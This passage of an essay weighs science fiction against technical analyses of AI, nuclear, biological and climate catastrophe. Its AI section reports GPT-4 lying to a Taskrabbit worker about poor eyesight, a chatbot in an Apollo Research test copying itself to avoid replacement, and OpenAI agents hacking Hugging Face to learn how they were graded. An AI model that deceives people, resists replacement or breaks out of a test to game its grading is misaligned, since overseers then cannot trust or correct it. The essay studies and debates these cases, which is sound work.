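Sontag drew her conclusions from the films and did not measure their effect on viewers. Vicsek and Pinter found a related pattern among the students they studied, who usually placed the worst film-like futures 100 to 200 years away. This let them grant that the films had a point without feeling any urgency. Sontag also claimed that science fiction films contain no social criticism, which fits the monster films better than later ones. *Disaster, dystopia, and exploration*, a dissertation on science fiction cinema from 1959 to 1971, finds that films from the United States, Western Europe and Japan often used disaster and dystopia to criticise social and technological change.

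### What analysts miss without stories

Defenders of fiction can reply that people who ignore stories have blind spots too, and Yudkowsky supplies some of the best examples. People on flood plains who have seen only small floods tend not to prepare for large ones, because they don't expect anything worse than the worst flood they remember. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics, relied on a model built from past market behaviour. In 1998 markets moved in a way that was almost impossible according to the model, and the fund lost more than $500 million in one day. Its managers had treated the historical record as a nearly complete list of what could happen, and a story might have suggested other possibilities.

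Yudkowsky's own change of view helps the defenders of these stories. When he first compared future technologies, he worried about an engineered virus, while AI caused him "not the least anxiety". After much more detailed study, his worries reversed. He blames his first ranking on the habit of letting a technology's expected benefits make its risks look small. Films had been showing machines out of control for decades by then. He could not have learned from them how likely this was, but they could have led him to consider the question sooner.

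There are also few good alternatives to fiction. Drezner thought the best real comparison he had seen for advanced AI was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

Yudkowsky thinks films are a harmful source of ideas because remembered plots stop people from using their own imagination. He uses information theory to explain why it matters so much which ideas people consider. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim. Suppose a future like *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, is so specific that its odds start at 1 to 2^100. Then 98 bits of evidence bring the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and seven more bits bring them to 32 to 1, or 97%. Almost all the evidence is needed to justify considering this future rather than countless others. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AI will put people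 in capsules has skipped that step, and may treat the idea as if it started at 20%.

The argument from reasoning errors is therefore strongest when people estimate probabilities. A film's existence is almost no evidence that its plot is likely, and each added detail makes the plot less likely. The argument is weaker when people are looking for hypotheses, if they also draw on other sources and do not favor the film's idea from the outset. An analyst who has watched *The Terminator* could drop the time travel, the hatred of humanity and the sudden awakening, and keep the question of what happens when a government lets software control nuclear weapons. The analyst could not answer that question from the film, but might be able to from records of false alarms and tests of the software.

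## The view that talk of AI catastrophe is itself science fiction

A sceptic might object that an analyst who asks what happens when software controls nuclear weapons has still taken the question from a film. Matthew Green's jibe about people who had seen *The Terminator* too many times expresses that suspicion. Fuller criticisms of AI risk research usually mix three claims, which are that the fear comes from stories and religion rather than evidence, that talk of distant doom distracts from harms AI does now, and that such talk helps the companies that sell AI. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

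### Where the fear comes from

*AI as Social Technology* (2026), written by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, begins: "Our debates about 'AI' grow out of 1990s science fiction". They are referring to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 urged people to prepare for the "Singularity", when AI would rapidly pass human intelligence and people would either be wiped out or become like gods. Many of the people who built and funded today's AI believed in this future and planned their businesses around it. Language models, which now seem to fulfil Vinge's prophecy, arrived more than twenty years after he made it.

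Farrell and Shalizi think it is a mistake to see language models as agents in the making. They compare the models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, because a language model connects its users with the many people who wrote its training text. They think science fiction stories about AI are too simple, because real change will come from flawed technology interacting with flawed institutions.

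Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, traced the pattern back much further in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that popular books by futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil follow the outline of a Jewish or Christian apocalypse, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and the saved receive new bodies. He was mainly describing hope, so his work explains the promises made for AI better than the fear of it.

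The philosopher Émile Torres belonged for ten years to what critics call the TESCREAL movement, whose name is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism. According to Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, the movement wants superintelligent AI to help create posthuman species that will colonise the universe. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, adds that the field of AI safety began when members realised that the technologies they needed for this utopia might also destroy everyone. The computer scientist Bill Joy responded to the same danger in 2000 by calling for a halt to whole fields of research. Bostrom and Yudkowsky found that unacceptable because it would have meant giving up the utopia.

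Torres does not use this history of the fear to dismiss the danger. Torres expects the human species to die out if companies build a superintelligence that serves the movement's vision. Someone can therefore accept this account of where the fear came from and still expect a catastrophe.

### Two famous anecdotes

The science writer Amanda Gefter makes a more specific case in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) by checking two popular anecdotes against the records of the experiments behind them.

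The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that OpenAI's GPT-4, unable to solve a captcha (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), hired a human through the site Taskrabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. The transcripts show that researchers had told the model to hire someone and had given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They also dealt with the worker on its behalf and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. Harari's version closely follows OpenAI's system card (a document describing a model's training and failures), which leaves out this help.

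The other anecdote comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer. In a 2025 lecture, he described a chatbot that learned it was about to be replaced and copied itself to another server, which he took as a sign that it did not want to be shut down. According to transcripts Gefter cites from the safety organisation Apollo Research, researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then showed it a company email explaining why its replacement would drop this goal and how the chatbot could copy itself.

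Gefter's correction is valuable because much of the drama in both anecdotes came from the people who set up the scenarios, and repeating them without the prompts gives a misleading account. But the model itself made up the lie about poor eyesight. Hinton also told Gefter that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, and the essay does not compare that paragraph with the Apollo transcripts.

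The prompts do not refute Hinton's underlying argument either. He holds that an intelligent agent will work out that it must survive to achieve whatever goal people give it. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. A chatbot that copies itself to protect a goal its users assigned is roughly what the argument predicts, although the email made copying very easy.

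The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Gefter that the argument is about thirty years old and misdescribes intelligence, since a person sent to fetch coffee does not first try to gather all the world's resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo went further, arguing that things are good or bad for a living cell because it has to let nutrients in while holding itself together. What a language model writes does not affect whether it continues to exist, so on this account it cannot care about survival, and survival cannot be a mere step towards some other goal.

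Di Paolo may be right about caring, but a chess program protects its queen without caring about it. Safety depends on what a system does, and Mitchell allowed that AI systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

Gefter concluded in April 2026 that people need not fear AI systems resisting shutdown and taking over unless someone tells the systems to. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, an October interview with Lehmann (2026), Kaplan still rejects predictions of doom.

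### How much an origin can prove

Where a belief came from does not settle whether it is true. H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* inspired Robert Goddard as a boy, and he went on to build and fly the first liquid-fuelled rocket. But the origin of someone's intuition can affect how much weight other people should give it.

Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, then learns that a respected researcher fears one. If 80% of such researchers would be afraid if the danger were real, and 20% if it were not, the reader's estimate should rise to about 31%. Now suppose films and novels are so influential that 60% would be afraid even if there were no danger. The same researcher's fear should then raise the estimate only to about 13%. If researchers would be equally likely to be afraid whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 10%.

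These figures are invented, but they show that tracing the fear of AI to fiction can, at most, return the reader to the starting estimate, because it removes a reason to believe in the danger but gives no evidence of safety. It also has little bearing on evidence that others can check, such as the log of an experiment.

The history is also more complicated than the origin claim suggests, because fiction and technical reasoning were already mixed decades before Vinge's essay. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) in the same sentence.

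Fiction alone does not explain Yudkowsky's change of mind about AI either. According to Arc Magazine, he declared in 1998 that if it came down to humans or machines, he was with the machines, and in 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to help bring on the Singularity. He later came to fear AI, but the idea he had taken from science fiction had not changed.

Not all campaigners welcome the films either. According to Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons, sees the Terminator as a persistent obstacle to its work. People can still be influenced by a story they find unhelpful, however.

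The same kind of argument can be used against sceptics. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to the best-known sceptical account of AI, suggests that the account is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be so, but it no more refutes the account than a resemblance to science fiction refutes warnings of catastrophe.

In American legal debate, the claim that fears of AI come from science fiction has become an argument about policy. According to this argument, decades of films and television series about murderous computers and robots have encouraged audiences to see AI in a bad light, and policymakers should allow for this distortion before acting on proposals for an industry pause, a moratorium set by law, or a federal agency with power to license advanced AI. A pause might be hard to lift because of status quo bias, the preference for leaving things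 as they are, and licensing could slow innovation and make companies less competitive.

These drawbacks deserve attention, but they would be just as large if there were no films about robots. If the danger is real, they might be worth accepting. Status quo bias can also favour inaction, because people used to lightly regulated development may be reluctant to change it.

### Attention to present harms

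The claim that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms can hold even if the predictions of catastrophe are right. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored what companies were already doing. They named the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power, and they asked for laws requiring companies to be transparent. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of an AI paradise and of an AI apocalypse as forms of the same hype.

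*On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) connects such threats to a "pool of worry", the idea that people can worry about only so much at once. On this view, a charismatic threat might draw concern away from duller ones, much as pandas attract donations that less appealing animals do not. This supposed effect, in which attention to one risk reduces attention or money for another, is called crowding out.

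Talk of doom can crowd out the causes that Gebru and Bender care about only if worry or money is limited and the talk diverts some of it from present AI harms, rather than from unrelated subjects such as tax reform. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) see only a "false appearance of scarcity" and argue that work on safe machines would also help with many present problems. This is true of some work. A control that stops an AI agent from emptying a bank account is useful whether or not anyone believes AI could cause extinction. But a foundation cannot spend the same grant twice, and a legislature has limited time for hearings, so their reply does not refute the claim.

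Whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms is an empirical question. Survey experiments have found little evidence that reading about AI catastrophe makes people care less about present harms, though they cannot show whether it affects grants or hearings.

The line between real present harms and speculative future ones is also less clear than the argument implies. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, but that this had not happened. The harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health, however, surprised most observers.

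### Who gains from talk of doom

A warning that a product might end the world is also a claim that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Gefter calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy", and notes that companies publish system cards voluntarily. The Taskrabbit case supports her, because what OpenAI left out made GPT-4 look more capable than it was. Other critics apply the argument more widely:

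- Companies and commentators alike have learned to use the public's taste for apocalypse to gain attention, according to CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from a Washington think tank.
- Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces the bold predictions of AI researchers partly to vague basic concepts, and partly to the temptation to exploit the turmoil around AI.
- Warnings from chief executives and former employees look like a public service, but Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, argues that they conceal reactionary political aims.

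The Hugging Face case shows how the choice of words can serve a company. Saying that the agents broke out makes the product sound formidable, while saying that OpenAI failed to restrict them makes the company sound careless. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) reports that three months of reporting and research supported the second description. Higgins blames the early panic on journalists and observers who accepted the industry's account. But the two descriptions are compatible. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, but also think that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem.

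Commercial interest may explain why companies repeat warnings of AI catastrophe, but the timing makes it a poor explanation of why people first believed them. Bostrom published his paper on existential risks in 2002, when no company had a superintelligence to sell. If Farrell and Shalizi are right that the myths are at least twenty years older than language models, marketing departments cannot have invented them. Torres says that the founders of the main AI companies started them to realise a utopian vision, and that profit became a significant motive only after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

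This view also has trouble explaining warnings from people who leave AI companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, Torres saw an apparently coordinated effort to publicise the resignation. Perhaps it was coordinated, but people can coordinate publicity for a warning they sincerely believe. Those who leave may gain attention or standing, but they no longer need to sell the company's product.

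Companies also sometimes hold back their own models. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months, citing the risk of misuse. Critics called this a publicity stunt. The charge was plausible because OpenAI was not yet selling access to its models, so it lost little by waiting. But if critics treat a release as proof of greed and a delay as proof of marketing, no conduct could count against the interest claim. A better version would predict that companies issue warnings when doing so does little harm to their business and fall silent when it would do a lot. The best tests of that prediction are delays that give rivals a chance to catch up and admissions that expose a company to lawsuits.

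### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the story of a superintelligent machine without diagnosing the people who believe it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as something like a separate species.

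They do not use "normal" to mean minor. In their account, a new capability affects society only after companies have turned it into products, users have learned to work with them, and organisations and laws have adapted. Each stage takes time, and people can change the outcome at each one. Their central claim, stated in their 2025 guide, is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They add that controlling AI without first aligning it did not seem particularly hard.

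Events in 2026 tested both statements. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during evaluation, before any deployment. Kapoor and Narayanan now say they paid too little attention to risks in development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, because they had underplayed how uneven its abilities are.

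They do not think the whole framework has failed. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, which fits the prediction that danger will grow gradually and visibly. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they expect extra money to achieve more in control than in alignment. Other critics of the industry dislike the framework itself, including Watters (2026) in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for educators.

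The largest remaining uncertainty is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor gave it little space because they thought obstacles outside the technology would still slow its effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some such break with the past occurs, but added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

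In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will measure progress towards it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and institutions to set the pace of social change. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by AI agents. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues is based instead on AI's contribution to one company's progress. Both findings may be correct, because an AI system could fail to write a good paper alone and still make human researchers much faster.

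## How the stories compare with technical analyses of nuclear, biological and climate risk

More evidence exists for checking stories about nuclear weapons, disease and the climate than for checking stories about AI. It includes logs of false alarms, interceptor tests, death tolls and temperature measurements. The best nuclear films are fairly accurate about how people would make decisions but much less accurate about how the crisis would begin. The best-known climate film starts from a real mechanism but speeds it up beyond what is physically possible. Of these three subjects, engineered disease is the hardest to check stories about, because governments have kept so much of the record secret.

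### How a nuclear war might start

In *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged general orders a nuclear attack; in *Fail Safe*, a piece of equipment fails; and in *WarGames* (1983), a military computer cannot tell a game from a war. All three crises break out suddenly in peacetime from a single failure.

These plots had some basis in fact. *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe* both carried a notice that, according to the US Air Force, its safeguards would prevent such events. Declassified papers later showed that President Eisenhower had given some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, so a general who could act without the president was less far-fetched than the notice implied. Warning systems also produced false alarms. In 1979 a training tape made American screens show a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet satellite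 system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he doubted that a real attack would consist of only five missiles.

In each case people caught the error, and it helped that no war was going on. The same signal would be much easier to believe during a war. Kimball (2025), the director of the Arms Control Association, writes in the essay *Film Perspective* that most analysts expect a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies to result from a regional war with Russia, China or North Korea. Warning systems might then detect dozens or hundreds of missiles. Kimball also lists a war between India and Pakistan among the conflicts that could turn nuclear.

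In the analysts' scenarios, therefore, two governments fight, threaten and misread each other for days or months before a nuclear attack, a period most films omit. The attack and the decision how to respond then unfold as quickly as they do on screen. *A House of Dynamite* covers the 18 minutes before a missile hits Chicago, and Kimball considers its portrayal of tired, distracted and poorly informed officials realistic. The American president alone can order a nuclear strike. Nearly all of the country's 400 land-based missiles are ready for prompt launch, and because an enemy could destroy many of them in their silos, the president would be under pressure to use them before the attack arrived.

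Kimball points out that the president could wait, because at any time about 950 American warheads are at sea on submarines that an attacker cannot destroy. The remedies he favours therefore include more time for decisions, pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, reliable contact between rival governments, and smaller arsenals. In *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe*, by contrast, the characters mostly try to call back bombers.

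### Would both interceptors miss?

The most detailed public argument about a disaster film's accuracy concerns one scene in *A House of Dynamite*. The United States fires two interceptors from Alaska at the incoming missile, and both fail. Each interceptor is a rocket carrying a "kill vehicle", which has to steer itself into the warhead in space. An official has put the success rate at 61%, and the secretary of defence angrily compares the $50 billion system to a coin toss.

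Kimball counts 12 successes in 21 tests since 1999, or 57%. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) reports 11 in 20, or 55%. These totals depend partly on what counts as a success. In a 2006 test the interceptor only grazed the target, which the Missile Defense Agency scored as a success but the Pentagon's independent test office did not.

An interceptor with a 57% success rate misses 43% of the time. If the two shots are independent, both miss about 18% of the time (0.43 × 0.43). With the film's own figure of 61%, both miss about 15% of the time. "Coin toss" is a fair description of a single interceptor, but it understates the odds for a pair, which would stop the missile about four times in five.

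However, it is generous to assume that interceptors fail independently, because those of the same design can share a defect, and a decoy that fools one may fool them all. The last column below shows the results if, in a hypothetical 20% of attacks, a shared fault makes every interceptor miss, while the success rate of a single shot stays at 57%.

| Interceptors fired | Chance that all miss if shots are independent | Chance that all miss with a shared fault in 20% of attacks |
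|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% |
| 4 | 3% | 21% |
| 5 | 1% | 20% |

Firing more interceptors solves most of the problem if the shots are independent, but soon stops helping if they are not. The test record cannot show which column is closer to the truth, because the Pentagon has used more than one interceptor in only one test, which used two.

The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the system, objected to the scene in an internal memo of 16 October 2025. According to The Japan Times (2025), the memo was meant to ensure that the agency's leaders were not "surprised" when the film came up in meetings. TheWrap's *Pentagon Insists ‘A House of Dynamite’ Nuclear Attack Is ‘Vastly Different’* quotes the memo's main claim, that the interceptors "have displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade".

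The physicist Laura Grego, who helped to lead the American Physical Society study, replied that there had been only three tests in the past decade. All three succeeded, which is encouraging, but a system that worked 57% of the time would succeed in three out of three tests about 19% of the time. In *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* (Grego, 2025), she adds that all the tests were of the simplest kind. According to the Physical Society study, the Pentagon scripted the tests, and in every successful one it chose a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark background. Only two tests used a target with the range of an intercontinental missile.

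The agency has a point about the older failures. The interceptors carry three types of kill vehicle with different test records, so a total that includes the early models may understate what the newest can do, but three tests are too few to tell. Senator Markey (2025) called the 100% claim misleading and wrote to the defence secretary to ask for the data behind it.

The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) takes a position between the two. According to its report for the 2025 fiscal year, *Missile Defense System*, the system has shown it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, provided that all its sensors are working. The film's missile has no apparent countermeasures, which supports the agency's position. But a suspected cyberattack in the film has blinded part of the early-warning network, so the test office's condition is not met.

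The film also understates some details and overstates others. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *What ‘A House of Dynamite’ Gets Right and Wrong About Missile Defense* (2025) objects that the military would fire more than two interceptors at a lone missile. The Physical Society study puts the number at four or five for each object that might be the warhead. The real system has cost about $63 billion by Grego's figure, not the film's $50 billion. Just Security's *Could “A House of Dynamite” Spark a Public Rethink of Nuclear Risk?* (2025) adds that satellites would probably identify the attacking country quickly, which would remove much of the film's mystery.

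Two misses would be bad luck, but quite plausible given the record. The lone missile is less realistic, and it makes the defence look more useful than it would probably be. The United States has 44 interceptors. If it fired four or five at each incoming object, including decoys, it would run out after about ten objects. Kimball and Grego both argue that a larger shield would lead Russia and China to build more missiles, and the success rate of one interceptor cannot show whether they are right.

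### After the explosions

In *On the Beach*, fallout drifts south until it has killed everyone. Researchers now worry more about hunger than about fallout. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026), Stanford's announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, gives a rough estimate that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people. Fallout could kill about a tenth as many people as the explosions, and the collapse of farming about ten times as many.

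The danger to harvests depends on how high the smoke from burning cities rises. Rain soon washes out smoke that stays low, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere is above the rain and can block sunlight for years. The surface then becomes colder and drier, and growing seasons shorten.

*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) reviews model predictions of the effects of nuclear war. A war between India and Pakistan that put 5 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year, a larger loss than any on record from natural causes. Wars on this scale could threaten 1 to 2 billion people with famine. A war between the United States and Russia could produce 150 million tonnes of smoke, and about 6 billion people might starve.

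A separate study of maize, which PreventionWeb summarises, found that annual production would fall by 7% after a regional war and by as much as 80% after a global one. It recommends storing kits of seed for fast-growing varieties that tolerate cold. Scriptwriters would be unlikely to choose this practical remedy.

The estimate of 6 billion deaths depends heavily on how people respond. It assumes that international trade stops, that people waste no food and eat half of all livestock in the first year, and that each country gives full rations to as many people as it can feed and nothing to the rest. Rivers and colleagues (2024) concluded that if trade continued and countries adapted quickly and shared food, they could prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths. But Robock and colleagues think their models probably understate the harm, because the models leave out fallout, damage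 to the ozone layer, and the loss of fertiliser, transport and public order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could cause failures in water, power and finance far from the explosions.

The US National Academies assessed the whole chain in a 2025 report that Congress had requested. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its instructions excluded fallout. It proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield weapons, far more than exist today, and some had assumed that countries would fire their entire arsenals. The committee thought they would more likely fire about half.

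The committee found the science strongest on how the climate would respond to a given amount of smoke in the stratosphere, which researchers can simulate fairly well. They know much less about the fires that would produce the smoke and how societies would cope with the consequences. The committee noted the paradox that policymakers most need answers where the uncertainty is greatest.

According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet. They disagree mainly about whether a nuclear war would put it there. Since the 1980s, researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally expected severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. Ross thinks institutional interests have influenced the dispute, and faults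 the weapons laboratories for not working with their civilian colleagues. These criticisms are a reason for joint studies, but they are not evidence of how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

None of these famine estimates amounts to extinction, since even 6 billion deaths would leave about 2 billion people alive. In the 2022 study behind an earlier, widely quoted estimate of more than 5 billion deaths, Australia and New Zealand still had enough food. Nevil Shute's choice of Australia for his last survivors is therefore plausible, but the danger there would probably come from disrupted trade and desperate refugees rather than fallout. *Threads*, which shows failed harvests and years of slow decline, is closer to current research, though scientists still disagree about whether it would get as cold as it does in the film.

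### The designer germ and the biological record

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), which President Clinton read and took seriously, a scientist who wants to reduce the world's population releases an engineered disease in New York. The film *12 Monkeys* has a similar culprit. In such stories, one brilliant person can create and spread a disease in order to cause mass death, and a small team of investigators has to stop it.

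The real record looks quite different. Natural outbreaks have killed by far the most people. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million, and by the World Health Organization's estimate Covid-19 led to about 15 million deaths in its first two years. (Scientists still dispute whether Covid-19 began with an animal or a laboratory accident.)

Accidents have killed far fewer people, but they have happened in well-equipped institutions. The last person to die of smallpox caught it in 1978 in a British university building that housed a smallpox laboratory. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat for more than a decade.

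States have built the largest biological weapons programmes but have seldom used the weapons. Lentzos and colleagues list only two documented cases, both secret. Germany tried to infect livestock during the First World War, and Japan experimented on civilians in Manchuria in the 1930s. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

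Cults and other small groups have attempted only a handful of biological attacks, and most achieved little. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon, hoping to influence a local election. They made about 750 people ill and killed nobody. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried repeatedly to spread disease in the early 1990s without any known deaths. It then turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

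The closest real match to the lone scientist of fiction is probably the sender of the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that a researcher at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them, but he died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the culprit worked inside a government programme meant to protect people from such weapons, unlike the outsider in the stories.

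This history suggests that mass attacks have been much harder than novelists imply. It is weaker evidence about the future, because a few failures cannot rule out a rare success, and new tools, including AI, may remove some of the obstacles that stopped earlier groups.

Lentzos and colleagues explain why it is hard to do better than this. Analysts disagree about which countries have had biological weapons programmes because they disagree about whether a government decision, some research or a way to deliver a weapon is enough to count as one. Governments hid the programmes behind code names and in laboratories that were missing from ordinary maps, and officials have since destroyed or classified many of the papers. Access to secrets does not solve the problem. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, CIA analysts concentrated on technical clues about Iraqi weapons and gave too little weight to the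 political and economic conditions that proved decisive. A senior CIA official predicted that "five years from now we will know even less".

Analysts still have to make assumptions about who an attacker is, what they want and how capable they are. Lentzos and colleagues list fiction among the influences on such judgements, along with terrorist attacks, defectors' accounts, alarming experiments and natural epidemics. A critic of *A House of Dynamite* can check the film against 20 or so interceptor tests, but there is no comparable list to show that the villain of *The Cobra Event* is unrealistic. An analyst can therefore keep that character in mind without anyone having to defend it.

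The fictional villain who wants to end the world can also distract from other possibilities. Lentzos and colleagues are concerned about states as well as terrorists. They think a government might use a new biological weapon covertly in a small operation, or openly in a war so serious that breaking the ban seemed worth the consequences. The government wouldn't be trying to end the world in either case, although a contagious disease could spread further than it intended.

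A real pandemic would last longer than those in most stories, with waves over months or years, and some isolated communities might escape it. Recorded epidemics have destroyed whole societies, particularly in the Americas after 1492, but none has come close to wiping out humanity. Most of the concern about extinction is about engineered diseases, which might behave differently.

Many useful defences do not depend on identifying a culprit. Early detection, fast vaccine production, protective equipment and well-staffed hospitals would help whether an outbreak began naturally, in a laboratory accident or with a terrorist attack. Safer laboratories would reduce accidents, and inspections might deter states from developing biological weapons, but the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate.

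### The sudden freeze

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, melting ice shuts down an Atlantic current. Within days, enormous storms draw frigid air down from high in the atmosphere and freeze people where they stand. Ice buries New York, and the surviving Americans flee to Mexico.

The storms in *The Day After Tomorrow* freeze people by pulling down cold air from the upper atmosphere. This is physically impossible because sinking air is compressed and warms by about 10°C for every kilometre it descends. Air that started ten kilometres up at −50°C would be dangerously hot, at nearly 50°C, when it reached the ground.

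The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation is a real current. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface, cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. Rain and melting ice add fresh water, which is lighter, so less surface water sinks. The weaker current then carries less salt north, which makes the water there lighter still. Beyond a threshold known as a tipping point, this feedback could continue without further warming. About 12,900 years ago, a weakening of the circulation probably helped to cool the North Atlantic region sharply within decades, and the cold lasted for more than a thousand years.

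The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, concluded in 2021 that the Atlantic overturning circulation would very likely weaken this century, but it had only medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Two studies published in 2025 seem to conflict. In the first, *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker and colleagues tested 34 climate models with very high levels of greenhouse gases or large additions of fresh water. The circulation weakened but did not stop in any of them, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface.

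In *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections*, Drijfhout and colleagues looked beyond 2100, where most projections stop. The northern part of the Atlantic overturning circulation shut down in 70% of model runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. These are shares of a fairly small set of runs and should not be read as probabilities.

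The two findings conflict less than they appear to. They cover different periods, and a weak, wind-driven current can count as survival in one study and as shutdown in another. The effect on Europe depends mainly on how much heat still reaches it. Van Westen and Baatsen (2025) modelled a collapse in a world about 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures. In their model, winters in north-western Europe became far colder, with extremes of around −20°C in London and below −45°C in Oslo about once a decade. Much greater global warming largely offset this cooling.

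The film's basic premise that global warming could make part of the world colder is therefore sound. But the change would take decades or longer and would not start an ice age across the hemisphere. Much of the harm would come from effects that are harder to film, such as shifts in tropical rainfall, poorer harvests and higher seas along the American east coast.

Damage from warming is also building up without any such collapse. The planet is already about 1.3°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. nuclear-news' *Cryosphere faces permanent damage when world overshoots 1.5C, scientists warn* (2026) describes a United Nations report on ice and snow. The report warns of permanent losses if warming passes 1.5°C and rejects the idea that the world could manage an overshoot to 2°C or 3°C. The scientists want countries to cut emissions and then remove enough carbon from the air to bring warming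 below 1°C, ideally by 2150. This remedy would take longer than a lifetime but would still be worth pursuing after a target had been missed, whereas governments in the film can only evacuate people.

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues (2022) argued that fellow scientists had paid too little attention to warming above 3°C and to how it might combine with famine, war and disease. Such a combination would be closer to the slow decline that Liu and colleagues called a boring apocalypse than to a sudden freeze. Its probability is also very hard to estimate, because the outcome would depend on how governments and societies behaved under strain.

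### Published estimates for the four risks

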